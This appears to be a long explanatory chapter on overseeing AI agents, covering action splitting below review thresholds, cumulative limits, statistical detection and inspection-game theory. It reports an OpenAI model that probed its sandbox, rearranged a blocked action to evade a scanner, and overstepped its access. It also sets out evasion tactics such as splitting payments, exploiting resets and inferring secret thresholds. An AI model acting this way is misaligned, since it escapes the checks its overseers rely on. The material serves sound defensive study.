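Staying below a threshold reduces what an agent can gain only if it can act just once. In the earlier bunching example, a system that could get 200 from a single action did best to accept the review and keep 150. If it can act twice, two actions of 95.7, each just below the threshold, yield about 190, and neither is likely to reach a reviewer. Dividing one action into parts that each fall below the threshold is called splitting. An agent gains from splitting whenever the benefit adds up across actions but the review rule applies to each action separately.

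Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices and has a person review any payment above $500. The agent can move $18,000 without review by making 40 payments of $450. A per-action threshold $T$ limits the size of each unreviewed payment but not the number of payments $n$, so the agent can move up to $nT$ without review. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. At $250, the agent can move the same sum in 75 payments of $240, which is almost no extra work for software, but every legitimate payment between $250 and $500 would now need review.

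### What a cumulative limit must add up

A cumulative limit is a threshold on the total of many actions over a stated period or task. With a limit of $2,000 a day, four payments of $450 go through, for a total of $1,800. A fifth would bring the total to $2,250, so the software holds it for review. The software has to include the proposed payment in the total before releasing it. Otherwise, it would release the fifth payment and not hold one until the sixth.

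The agent can still make four payments a day and move the whole $18,000 in ten days. A second limit of $10,000 in any 30 days stops it at the 23rd payment, on the sixth day. The daily limit should cover any 24 hours rather than a calendar day. If the total resets at midnight, the agent could move $3,600 within minutes by making four payments just before midnight and four just after.

Separate accounts and separate agents multiply the limit in the same way:

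| What the limits add up | Most that $450 payments can move without review |
|---|---|
| One agent, one account, $2,000 per calendar day | $1,800 a day, or $3,600 around midnight |
| The same limit on each of three accounts | $5,400 a day |
| The same limit on each of ten agents | $18,000 a day |
| All agents and accounts together, $2,000 in any 24 hours | $1,800 in any 24 hours, or $54,000 in 30 days |
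| The same, plus $10,000 in any 30 days | $9,900 in 30 days |

The total limits the company's loss only if it covers every agent and account that could contribute to that loss. One person's instruction or one planted message can set several agents to work on the same thing, even if they aren't conspiring. The agents also have to share one counter that reserves money before each payment goes out. Otherwise, if ten agents check the total at the same moment and it is $1,350, each finds room for another $450, and together they can raise it to $5,850.

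A system can also total payments by recipient, which helps detect a single purchase split into several payments. A limit of $2,000 per supplier would stop any payment that took a supplier's total above that amount, but would allow forty smaller payments to forty different suppliers. An overall limit is still needed because an attacker may control several receiving accounts.

Some harms come from repeating an action that has no amount to add up. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to restart a service. Each restart is allowed, but enough of them keep the service offline, so the limit should be on the number of restarts. When an agent does many kinds of things, separate limits let it come close to every limit without exceeding any. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a common unit. The software prices each action by its potential cost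 and subtracts that price from a reserve for the task. When the remaining reserve can't cover an action, the software substitutes a safer one or escalates.

### Accumulating weak evidence

Money and restarts are easy to count. Often, though, the overseer has only risk scores, each slightly higher than usual. A running total of these doesn't work, because the scores of harmless actions add up too, and any agent that works for long enough will cross a fixed limit. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by subtracting an allowance at every step:

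$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{evidence}_t - \text{allowance}).$$

The sum starts at zero, and an alarm is raised when it exceeds a chosen level $h$. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long harmless spell does not offset the agent's later suspicious actions.

In the payment example, suppose the evidence is the dollars paid each day, the allowance is $500 and the alarm level is $2,000. An agent paying $1,800 a day adds $1,300 to the sum daily and crosses the alarm level on the second day. At $900 a day it adds $400 daily and crosses on the sixth day, after paying out $5,400. At $450 a day the sum stays at zero, and the agent moves its $18,000 in forty days. The rule therefore still allows splitting but forces the agent to go slowly, at a pace the overseer sets through the allowance.

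With noisy scores there is a trade-off between delay and false alarms. Suppose that the scores of harmless steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average rises to 1 when the agent starts doing something harmful. The best allowance is half of the rise one wants to detect, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, which is 0.5 here. The sum then tends to drift back towards zero during harmless work and to climb by about 0.5 a step afterwards. A standard approximation gives these averages:

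| Alarm level $h$ | Harmless steps before a false alarm | Harmful steps before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 |
| 8 | about 19,000 | 16 |

Raising the alarm level by 1 delays detection by two steps and makes false alarms nearly three times as rare, which is usually worth the delay. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states that, in general, if each step adds the logarithm of how many times more probable the observation is after the change than before it, setting $h = \ln\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ steps before a false alarm. In the example, that logarithm is the score minus 0.5, so $h = 5$ guarantees an average of at least 148 steps, well below the 938 in the table. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives lower bounds on any detector's delay and adds that the cumulative-sum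 rule approaches them as false alarms become rarer.

The ten-step estimate assumes that the agent raises its scores by one standard deviation. If it can keep the rise to a quarter of that, detection at $h = 5$ takes about 140 steps on average, and many tasks will be over by then.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested the rule on logs from language-model agents. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step and uses its prediction error as the evidence. In 1,002 runs with planted failures, such as endless loops or drift away from the goal, it caught more than a method that judged each step without memory of earlier ones. Its lead was 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the start of the failure, 14 points for four to eight steps, and 40 points for nine or more. Accumulation needs time to work, but in a public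 collection of agent failures that Dubey did not help build, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of starting, and the monitor caught only 4.8% overall.

The monitor also had to be calibrated separately for each agent. When calibrated on one model, it raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs. None of the failures was strategic, and an agent that tried to look normal would presumably produce weaker evidence at each step.

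### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

The cumulative-sum rule still adds up the scores of individual steps, so it relies on each harmful step raising its own score at least slightly. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace, and later creates a public link to the workspace. Each action is routine on its own, but together the three make a confidential document public.

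For two actions $a$ and $b$, the risk is

$$R(a,b) = r(a) + r(b) + r_{ab},$$

where $r_{ab}$ is the extra risk of doing both. A cumulative limit on risk scores adds up the first two terms and omits the third, which in this case is nearly all of the risk. Tightening the limit won't fix that. If each of the three file operations scores 0.01, they total 0.03, while an ordinary session of 100 such operations totals 1. Any limit low enough to stop the leak would stop the session after its second action.

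An overseer also cannot list all the combinations of actions in advance, because a task of 200 actions contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. A practical alternative is to track the data. If the software marks a file as confidential when the agent first opens it, and every copy keeps the mark, one rule about confidential material reaching a public place covers every route the material could take. The mark must also pass between agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes one agent reading from a sensitive source and a later one writing the value into a message or an outside service, where neither agent has to be malicious.

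Such rules cover only the combinations somebody foresaw. To catch the rest, a person or system has to review the full sequence of actions on the task and work out where it is heading. A person who approves steps one at a time isn't doing this. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, observes that a log may contain 47 approvals and no sign that anybody approved the result.

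### OpenAI's long-running model

This can happen without an attacker, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) shows. It describes an internally tested model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) so that it could post its results on a public site, although it had been told to post them only to an internal channel.

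In the case relevant to splitting, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to recover those solutions from the evaluation's own servers, but a scanner blocked the attempt. The model then rearranged the blocked action so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It stated in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

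That is strategic evasion by the definition used here, though the model seems to have been more overeager than hostile, since it was still trying to solve the problem it was given. Counting refusals, as Claude Code's auto mode does before it consults the user, offers little protection in such a case because an attempt that gets past the scanner isn't counted.

OpenAI concluded that a series of steps can lead to something nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable, and that a monitor that checks single actions can't follow what the model is trying to achieve over a long run. It paused internal access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, which it had been doing poorly. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint. This monitor can pause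 the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that it judged every miss to be low severity, but it gives no counts. The replays could not reproduce the original behaviour exactly, so some of the difference may be chance. The test also did not measure false alarms, because every task in the set had a history of misbehaviour.

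The severity judgements are also open to question. In one of the misses, the model explored machines in its owner's area and tried to get into some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, which did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, though it was relying on the new monitoring to find any.

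### How well monitors read a trajectory

A trajectory monitor has to decide whether and when to step in. Acting too soon interrupts harmless work, while acting too late fails to prevent the damage. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on 1,139 synthetic trajectories, each of which builds up to a hazard. Each has two marked turns, the first at which a sign of danger appears and the one at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor interrupts perfectly if it does so between these turns and names the right kind of hazard.

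The best of 16 language models, GPT-4o, stopped 40.7% of trajectories in the right window, after the first sign of danger but before it was too late. The average was 28.2%. On average, the models stopped 46.6% of trajectories before any sign of danger and 0.4% too late. Many of the premature stops seem to come from vocabulary. When the researchers rewrote the trajectories in neutral language, the word they replaced most often was "transfer". With the neutral wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved 115 of its premature stops into the right window, while QwQ-32B, which had stopped too early almost as often, moved only 27. A monitor that reacts to words like "transfer" will be a nuisance to anyone whose agent makes frequent payments.

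These results have some weaknesses. GPT-4o, the top scorer, also wrote the first set of labels, which may have favoured it, although people checked the labels and agreed with 90.4% of them. All 16 models are well behind the current frontier. The simulated agent was told to put efficiency ahead of safety, so it was careless and did not try to evade the monitor. Since every trajectory contains a hazard, the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would stop a harmless task.

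Lin and colleagues report something that sounds much better. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long trajectories. It keeps a compact summary of the trajectory and estimates two things before each action: the risk of immediate harm, and the risk that the steps so far are leading towards harm. For the second it uses a moving average,

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, p_t,$$

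in which $p_t$ is the latest estimate and $\beta$ sets how slowly old evidence fades. It combines this with an average over the most recent steps, so that a short burst of risk also counts. High immediate risk blocks the action, and a high combined score pauses it.

The two studies' results differ partly because stopping a trajectory long before the danger counts towards DreamGuard's 96.3%, while PASTABench counts it as an error. A trial of DreamGuard on running agents gives a better idea of its benefits and drawbacks. It reached a safety rate of 72.9%, so more than a quarter of the cases still failed on safety, and it preserved 90.4% of the agents' usefulness.

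*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of splitting, in which a malicious user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. Its method, ReDiR, trains a small added component to recover the safe behaviour that the model shows when it receives the whole task openly in one request. With ReDiR, the attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, compared with roughly 20% to 34% with the strongest rival defence.

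ReDiR shows the model the whole action, which the attacker has hidden from it. An agent that divides up its own action can already see the whole. In OpenAI's case, the model had the information about what the parts were for, but the scanner didn't. To detect that kind of splitting, a separate monitor needs to receive the trajectory.

### RATION and thresholds that rise

RATION, built by researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University, relies on cumulative limits instead of a model's judgement of the trajectory. At the start of a task, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits in it, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum per transfer or a maximum number of emails. Ordinary software then strictly enforces these limits and also counts three things that users rarely mention: the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text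 processed. RATION sets thresholds for these counts from records of similar harmless tasks, by default at the 95th percentile.

Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time and measured how often prompt injection attacks succeeded. AgentDyn and DTap are two sets of test tasks.

| Controls in force | AgentDyn | DTap, telecoms tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
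| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus thresholds from past behaviour | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Limits on totals more than halved the remaining attacks on AgentDyn but helped only a little on the telecoms tasks. The behavioural thresholds also helped on AgentDyn, but not at all on the telecoms tasks. The difference presumably depends on the attack, since one that needs only a single unauthorised call never builds up a total. The thresholds may also be useful when there is no attacker. In a separate test, a missing web page gave agents a reason to search beyond what the user had authorised, and the full system cut the share of unsafe runs from 83.3% to zero.

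Each of the three behavioural thresholds is set at the 95th percentile, so each will interrupt about one harmless task in twenty. To keep these interruptions mild, RATION holds a call that would exceed a threshold and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and reconsider. That threshold then rises to 1.5 times its previous value, though the user's own limits don't rise, and the agent may propose the same call again if it still thinks the call is necessary.

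After $k$ interventions the threshold is $1.5^k$ times the original, so five interventions raise it about 7.6 times, from 20 calls that change data to about 152, for example. Twelve raise it more than a hundredfold. The design relies on the agent honestly reconsidering after each intervention, which is reasonable in the setting it was made for. Du and colleagues trust the user and the agent's configuration, and they are guarding against planted text that misleads an agent that would otherwise do as the user asked. Reminding such an agent of the original request may well get it back on task. But an agent that is splitting an action on purpose can respond to every reminder by proposing the call again, and the threshold rises each time.

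An overseer who is worried about that can keep RATION's thresholds but require a person to approve each increase, so that five increases require five human decisions. The experiments ran without people, but Du and colleagues suggest that in interactive use the software should ask the user when the agent exceeds a limit. They also acknowledge that the present version doesn't cover cases where the combined risk isn't the sum of the individual risks, such as the three file operations.

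### Ordinary work also comes in small steps

The main difficulty with all of these designs is that most work is done in small steps. Forty payments of $450 may be for forty separate invoices. A programmer's agent changes a large system through hundreds of small edits, which is good practice because small changes are easier to check and undo.

Harmful splitting is probably rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag honest work. Suppose that agents carry out 10,000 tasks, 10 of which involve harmful splitting, and that a monitor catches 9 of those and flags 5% of the other 9,990 tasks. Of its about 509 alerts, only 9, or fewer than 2%, are correct.

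Comparing each task with others of its kind removes some false alarms. A month-end invoice run makes many more payments than an ordinary afternoon, and a limit based on past invoice runs allows for that. RATION groups past tasks by purpose for this reason. Normal activity also varies within a task, so *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in each score given the ones before it. For example, another invoice is expected after thirty in a row.

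The overseer can also review the actions before the agent starts. If the agent has forty invoices to pay, a person can check the list and approve $18,000 for those suppliers in one decision instead of forty. The software then holds any payment that isn't on the list. Huang describes coding tools that already do something similar by having the user approve the intended result before the agent writes any code. This works less well for open-ended tasks, where neither the user nor the agent knows the steps in advance.

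Small steps are also more suspicious when they follow a refusal. An agent that proposes forty small payments from the start most likely has forty bills to pay. But there are few innocent explanations if a reviewer has just refused a single payment of $18,000 and the agent then proposes forty of $450 to the same supplier. When actions after a refusal serve the same purpose as the refused action, the software could treat them as a new request for it and send them to the same reviewer. The rearranged action in OpenAI's account also came after a block.

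### Purpose and linked steps in the law

Lawmakers and courts have also had to distinguish splitting from ordinary small transactions. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers divide their deposits to avoid the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes this a crime when a person does it "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person is also breaking another law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

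The offence depends on the depositor's purpose. A shopkeeper who has $18,000 in hand and deposits it in two halves to avoid the report commits a crime, even if every dollar came from honest sales, while one who deposits $9,000 every week because that is what the shop takes does not. The Justice Department's *Sample Instruction* explains that in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court also required prosecutors to show that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement from September of the same year, and since then, according to the Justice Department, the purpose of evading the report has been enough.

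Purpose is harder to establish for an AI agent. OpenAI had unusually good evidence because the model wrote down why it was rearranging the action, but an overseer can't count on a model to do that. Moving the threshold, as in the test for bunching, can provide some evidence instead, because an agent that is avoiding review will probably resize its payments.

American tax law has a test that depends less on motive. Under the step-transaction doctrine, courts tax formally separate steps as one transaction when they belong together. Judges have used three versions of the test. In one, they ask whether there was a binding commitment to the later steps when the first was taken. In another, they ask whether the steps were parts of a plan intended from the start to reach a particular result, which involves intention, though not necessarily an intention to avoid tax. In the third, they ask whether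 the steps are so interdependent that the first would have been pointless without the rest.

The third version of the test applies best to agents. Each of forty invoices would be worth paying if the other 39 did not exist, so they count as forty payments. Forty instalments on one machine make little sense separately, so they count as one payment of $18,000 and should go to a reviewer, whatever the agent intended. The test can also link actions whose scores don't add up, if the software can tell that one prepares for another. That is hard to automate because an ordinary early step, such as opening a file, may prepare for almost anything.

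The two legal tests suit different decisions. Asking a person to approve linked payments as one payment takes one review and implies no wrongdoing, so a rule for linking steps can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. Withdrawing a model from use, as OpenAI did, has far greater consequences, so it matters a great deal whether the model divided the action to avoid review or because the work came in parts.

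## Publishing, hiding or randomising the point of review

A system can most easily stay just below a threshold, or divide an action into parts, when it knows where review begins. A designer who expects the system to adapt to the threshold can publish it anyway, keep it secret, or also review some actions at random, whatever their score. For example, a company that has a person check every payment above $500 could tell its AI agents the figure or hide it. It could also publish the figure and check a random one in twenty of the smaller payments, so that any payment might be checked.

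Much of the theory comes from arms control. During the Cold War, game theorists studied how an inspector limited to a few visits could deter a treaty partner from cheating, and others later applied their models to taxes, smuggling and policing.

### The inspection game

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the simplest version. An agent decides whether to comply or violate, and an inspector decides whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the inspector's second.

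| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent always complies, the inspector loses 1 by inspecting, so the inspector stops. The agent can then gain 2 by violating. Once it does, the inspector prefers to inspect, the agent goes back to complying, and the inspector again has a reason to stop.

In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. If the inspector inspects with probability $q$, violating is worth $-q + 2(1-q) = 2 - 3q$ to the agent. Complying is worth zero, so the agent is indifferent when $q = 2/3$. If the agent violates with probability $p$, inspecting is worth $2p - 1$ to the inspector and not inspecting is worth $-2p$, and these are equal when $p = 1/4$. So the agent violates a quarter of the time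 even though the inspector inspects two thirds of the time.

Harsher punishment doesn't reduce violations here. If the agent's loss from an inspected violation rises from 1 to 4, the inspection rate falls to one third but the violation rate stays at a quarter, because it depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result to George Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to criminal justice.

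An overseer who follows DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's cost rule is in a similar position. With the earlier costs of 200 for a wrong action and 10 for a review, the overseer reviews only when more than 5% of actions are harmful, so a strategic system can keep its harmful actions at about that rate. The overseer then loses 10 per action whether they review everything or nothing.

### Committing to a rate

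An overseer can do much better by committing to an inspection rate in advance and keeping to it even when reviews find nothing for months. Let $g$ be what the system gains from a harmful action that nobody inspects, and let $L$ be the difference that getting caught makes to it, including the gain it forgoes. Inspection with probability $q$ deters the action when

$$q \cdot L \ge g.$$

With $g = 1$ and $L = 19$, the share of actions reviewed, $q$, must be at least 1/19, or about 5.3%. Reviewing that share lowers the overseer's payoff by about 0.53 per action, compared with 10 in the game without commitment. Keeping the commitment is the hard part, because a successful programme finds nothing and looks like a waste of money. Software can help by automatically selecting actions at random and holding them for review, so nobody has to decide each day whether reviewing is still worthwhile.

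The 5.3% assumes that the reviewer always recognises a harmful action. If the reviewer recognises only a share $\lambda$, the condition becomes $q \lambda L \ge g$. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's paid testers achieved, $q$ would have to be 39%. At that rate, even reviewing every action wouldn't deter harmful actions if $L$ were less than about 7.4 times $g$.

Overseers often have a fixed number of reviews rather than a fixed rate. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who must spread a few visits over many periods while the other side watches and counts them. Suppose the inspector has one visit for ten periods, and the penalty for a violation equals the reward. The inspector uses the visit in the first period with probability 1/11. If it is still unused, the probability rises to 1/10 in the second period and so on up to 1/3 in the ninth, and the inspector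 always uses a remaining visit in the tenth. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector publicly commits to such a schedule, the other side acts legally as long as any visits remain.

An agent that knew its overseer had budgeted ten reviews for the day could behave well until the tenth, then misbehave without risk of review. Selecting each action for review independently at random avoids this problem, because a review now doesn't make a later one less likely. It also makes the reviewers' workload uneven.

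### Whether an AI system has anything to lose

The deterrence condition is hard to meet if $L$ is small. If the only consequence of getting caught is that the reviewer refuses the action, the system loses only the gain it sought. Then $L = g$, and the condition requires $q = 1$, which means reviewing everything. Random inspection can deter the system only if getting caught leads to something worse, such as ending the task, removing permissions, retraining the model or withdrawing it.

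Whether the system regards any of these as a loss depends on its goals. An agent that cares only about its current task loses the rest of that task if the overseer ends it early, so it may have a lot to lose at the start and almost nothing at the last step. OpenAI's tests of o3 suggest that some models respond to such losses, but those tests named the threat explicitly and don't provide a value for $L$.

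Outsiders who hijack an agent are harder to deter, because if the overseer shuts the agent down, they may lose only the effort of trying again. Deterrence also does little to prevent honest mistakes, or to stop an overeager agent that believes the user agreed to what it is doing.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the penalty as a training signal. One model answers a question, a second decides whether to audit the answer, and training rewards or penalises both according to the result. Neither model need care about the penalty in any ordinary sense, because by "incentivises" the paper means only that training makes a behaviour more probable. In the cases of interest, no pair of fixed choices is stable, and the equilibrium audit rate is again a gain divided by a loss. A stronger penalty for the first model gives the second less reason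 to audit.

The proposed remedy is a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards during training. On programming problems, it reduced false answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B by up to 52% compared with the best baseline. This is decent evidence that auditing can shape a model during training. It doesn't show that a finished model weighs its chances of getting caught, and a penalty after deployment doesn't change the model unless developers train on that penalty.

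Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, assume that the overseer cannot punish the AI but can run simulated tasks without letting it know which tasks are real. If a misaligned AI misbehaves whenever it can, the tests expose it before deployment. If it behaves well to pass the tests, it must also behave well in the real task, because it can't tell them apart. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests the overseer can make either effect as strong as desired. The second effect depends on the AI wanting the chance to act later, and both depend on tests it can't recognise.

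### What inspection finds without deterrence

Suppose that the system ignores the risk entirely. Inspection can still reveal the problem. If the overseer inspects each action with probability $q$ and recognises a harmful one with probability $\lambda$, the chance of finding at least one of $n$ harmful actions is

$$1 - (1 - q\lambda)^n.$$

If 200 actions are harmful and an inspector checks a random 2% of all actions, the inspector has a 98% chance of finding at least one harmful action, assuming they recognise every harmful action they check. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance falls to 33%, and they would have to check 20% of all actions to bring it back to 98%.

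*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to audits of a company's controls. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of 20 controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in them, which gives a 32% chance of catching a particular fault in one year and 69% over three. The book favours better detection over more auditors because automated checks are cheap. In the formula, doubling the detection rate has the same effect as doubling the number of checks, so the advice depends on their relative costs.

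Random inspection can miss many harmful actions before it catches one. If an overseer inspects 2% of actions and recognises every harmful one it inspects, it catches a system on its 50th harmful action on average. If it recognises only one in ten, the average rises to the 500th. Random inspection therefore suits small harms that recur. It has at most a 2% chance of stopping a single disastrous action at that rate, so an overseer should still review every action that could do that much damage.

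The random sample can also be used to estimate how many harmful actions fall below the threshold. If reviewers check 500 randomly chosen actions below the threshold and find no harm, the true share of harmful actions there is probably below 0.6%, or below 6% if reviewers recognise only one in ten harmful actions. A system can distort this estimate by making harmful actions harder to recognise, but not by adjusting its scores. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to threshold-triggered ones so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

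### Keeping the threshold secret

Keeping an enforcement threshold secret has worked in at least one setting. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2019) studied automatic speed cameras in a town outside Prague. Drivers knew the speed limit but not that the police sent tickets only to cars going at least 14 km/h over it. The data covered more than 1.2 million cars, including rides within the speed limit.

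After a ticket, the share of a car's rides above the limit fell from 30% to 20%, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70%. Most of the change came from drivers slowing to just below the published limit. They did not settle just under the secret enforcement cutoff, and the improvement lasted for at least two years. Dušek and Traxler conclude that drivers learned from a ticket that speeding was risky, but not where enforcement began. Their model predicts that drivers would cluster below the cutoff if they learned in finer detail.

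An AI agent may well learn a threshold more precisely than a driver can, because a driver gets only an occasional ticket, while an agent can receive thousands of immediate verdicts, and its operator may keep them all in a log. Each verdict shows whether a fixed threshold is above or below that action's score, so the range of possible thresholds narrows even if the agent is doing honest work and nobody is trying to find the threshold. Agents with access to the same log can all use this information. Staff can also leak the threshold, which was the concern at Spar Nord.

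The overseer can avoid this by drawing a new threshold for each action. An evader can then learn the distribution from past verdicts, but not the next threshold. As in the bunching example, this uncertainty makes an evader stay further below the average threshold. It also delays some honest actions that fall below the average. With an average threshold of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, an honest action scoring 90 would wait for review about 16% of the time.

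A secret threshold also hurts honest users. If the limit is published, an agent can request approval early and warn its user about the delay. Otherwise, the limit becomes apparent only when the software holds an action. Anthropic's rule that a user must name the exact operation is useful partly because users can read it.

Secrecy also makes the overseer less accountable. People outside the company can't tell whether it chose the threshold carefully or raised it to cut review costs, or whether it treats customers alike. Giving an independent auditor the rule and the logs would solve part of this. Random inspection needs much less secrecy, because the overseer can publish the rate and the method and hide only which actions it will inspect.

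### When to announce where the inspectors are

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether schools should announce what a test will cover, using speeding as an analogy. The answer depends on the costs of complying and of monitoring. If incentives are too weak to work everywhere, it is better to concentrate them in some places and announce where they apply. If they are strong enough, leaving people unsure where they apply produces good behaviour everywhere.

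Suppose there are 100 equally busy roads, and $g = 1$ and $L = 19$ for the drivers. Each road then needs at least a 1 in 19 chance of a patrol to meet the deterrence condition.

| What the police announce | Roads without speeding, 4 patrols | Roads without speeding, 6 patrols |
|---|---|---|
| The exact location of each patrol | 4 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| That all patrols are on 76 named roads | 76 | 76 |

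With six hidden patrols, each road has a 6% chance of having one, which is enough to deter speeding. With four, the chance is only 4%, and drivers speed everywhere. Announcing the exact locations of the four patrols protects those four roads. But the police can do far better by naming 76 roads and hiding which of them have patrols, because each named road then has a 4/76 chance of having one, which is exactly the 1/19 needed to deter speeding.

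Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional periods of unusually heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime, even when the people targeted are no more likely to offend than others. If a uniform rate of policing is too low to deter anyone, heavier policing at some times and places can still deter some people.

These arguments assume that drivers know how many patrols there are and compare the expected fine with the gain. The example also treats all roads and drivers as alike. An overseer who can review only 4% of AI agents' actions could announce that all random reviews will fall on the 76% with the most potential for harm. The other 24% would then get no random review, and an agent might try to disguise a harmful action as one of them.

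### Labels, penalties and false accusations

Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026), in *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, study that problem in taxation. Firms report their profits and classify their own activities, for instance as research or ordinary expenses. The tax authority wants to use different audit cutoffs for different classes, but a firm can then misreport its class as well as its profit.

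In their model, the authority commits to an audit policy that firms can see. The penalty for evading tax is $\pi$ times the amount evaded, so auditing with probability $1/\pi$ is enough to deter it. This is the same condition as $q = g/L$. The budget is too small to audit every report with that probability. Within each class, the authority audits low reported profits up to a cutoff, and firms with higher profits report exactly the cutoff. Some bunching therefore remains even under the best policy.

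Where the cutoffs differ between classes, the authority also has to verify the labels. If it audits profits up to €100,000 in one class and up to €60,000 in another, it must check that firms reporting between €60,000 and €100,000 in the second class belong there. Label checks cost less than profit audits, but they still cost something, so using the same cutoff for both classes is sometimes better. Hämäläinen and colleagues regard false labels, unlike bunched profits, as a sign that the policy isn't working.

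An overseer faces the same choice when an agent describes its own actions. Suppose the company reviews ordinary purchases above $100 but invoices only above $500. A person would then review a $300 payment only if the agent didn't label it an invoice, so the software should check for a matching invoice. The tax result assumes that audits always find misreporting, but the same analysis can allow for imperfect audits by multiplying the audit rate by the chance of detection.

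*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) extends the idea to classifiers. Strategic classification is the study of how to choose a classifier when the people it judges can change their features in response. Without audits, the usual advice is to give little weight to anything easy to fake, even when it is informative about honest applicants. In the paper's model, the firm can publish a detection rate for each feature as well as a penalty.

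In one example, a loan applicant can qualify by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6, faking income at a cost of 0.3, or faking an asset report at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off. If the firm detects 5% of fakes, the expected loss adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, so the applicant fakes the asset report at a total cost of 0.3. If it detects 40%, faking costs at least 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant makes this switch once detection reaches 20% for assets and 15% for income.

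Those rates depend on how much the honest route costs. If the credential cost only 0.4, detection rates of 10% for assets and 5% for income would be enough. For AI agents, approving legitimate requests quickly lowers the necessary inspection rate in the same way.

Audits sometimes accuse honest people, so more auditing isn't always better. In the model, welfare is highest at the audit intensity that just deters faking. Deterrence depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a firm could also save money by combining rare audits with severe penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm prefers this mix if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent audits with mild penalties. Withdrawing an AI system over one mistaken finding could similarly hurt everyone who relies on it.

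Several assumptions limit how far the result applies to agents, including that the firm's policy is public and that the chance of detection depends on which features someone fakes, not on how much they fake them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves noisy and partial verification as an open problem in its own model. Reviewers' time also matters. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) warn in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that more automated flagging can cause congestion instead of deterrence.

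### When nobody has inspected for a while

A commitment deters a system only if the system believes it. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or is short of capacity and rarely able to audit. Each period without an audit makes a shortage seem more likely to the firm.

Suppose a system believes there is an 80% chance that its overseer reviews 10% of actions and a 20% chance that staff shortages keep the rate at 1%. It expects a rate of 8.2%, which is above the 5.3% needed to deter it. If its first 16 actions go unreviewed, the rate it expects falls to 5.2%, which is too low to deter it. This happens about 19% of the time even when the overseer really does review 10% of actions.

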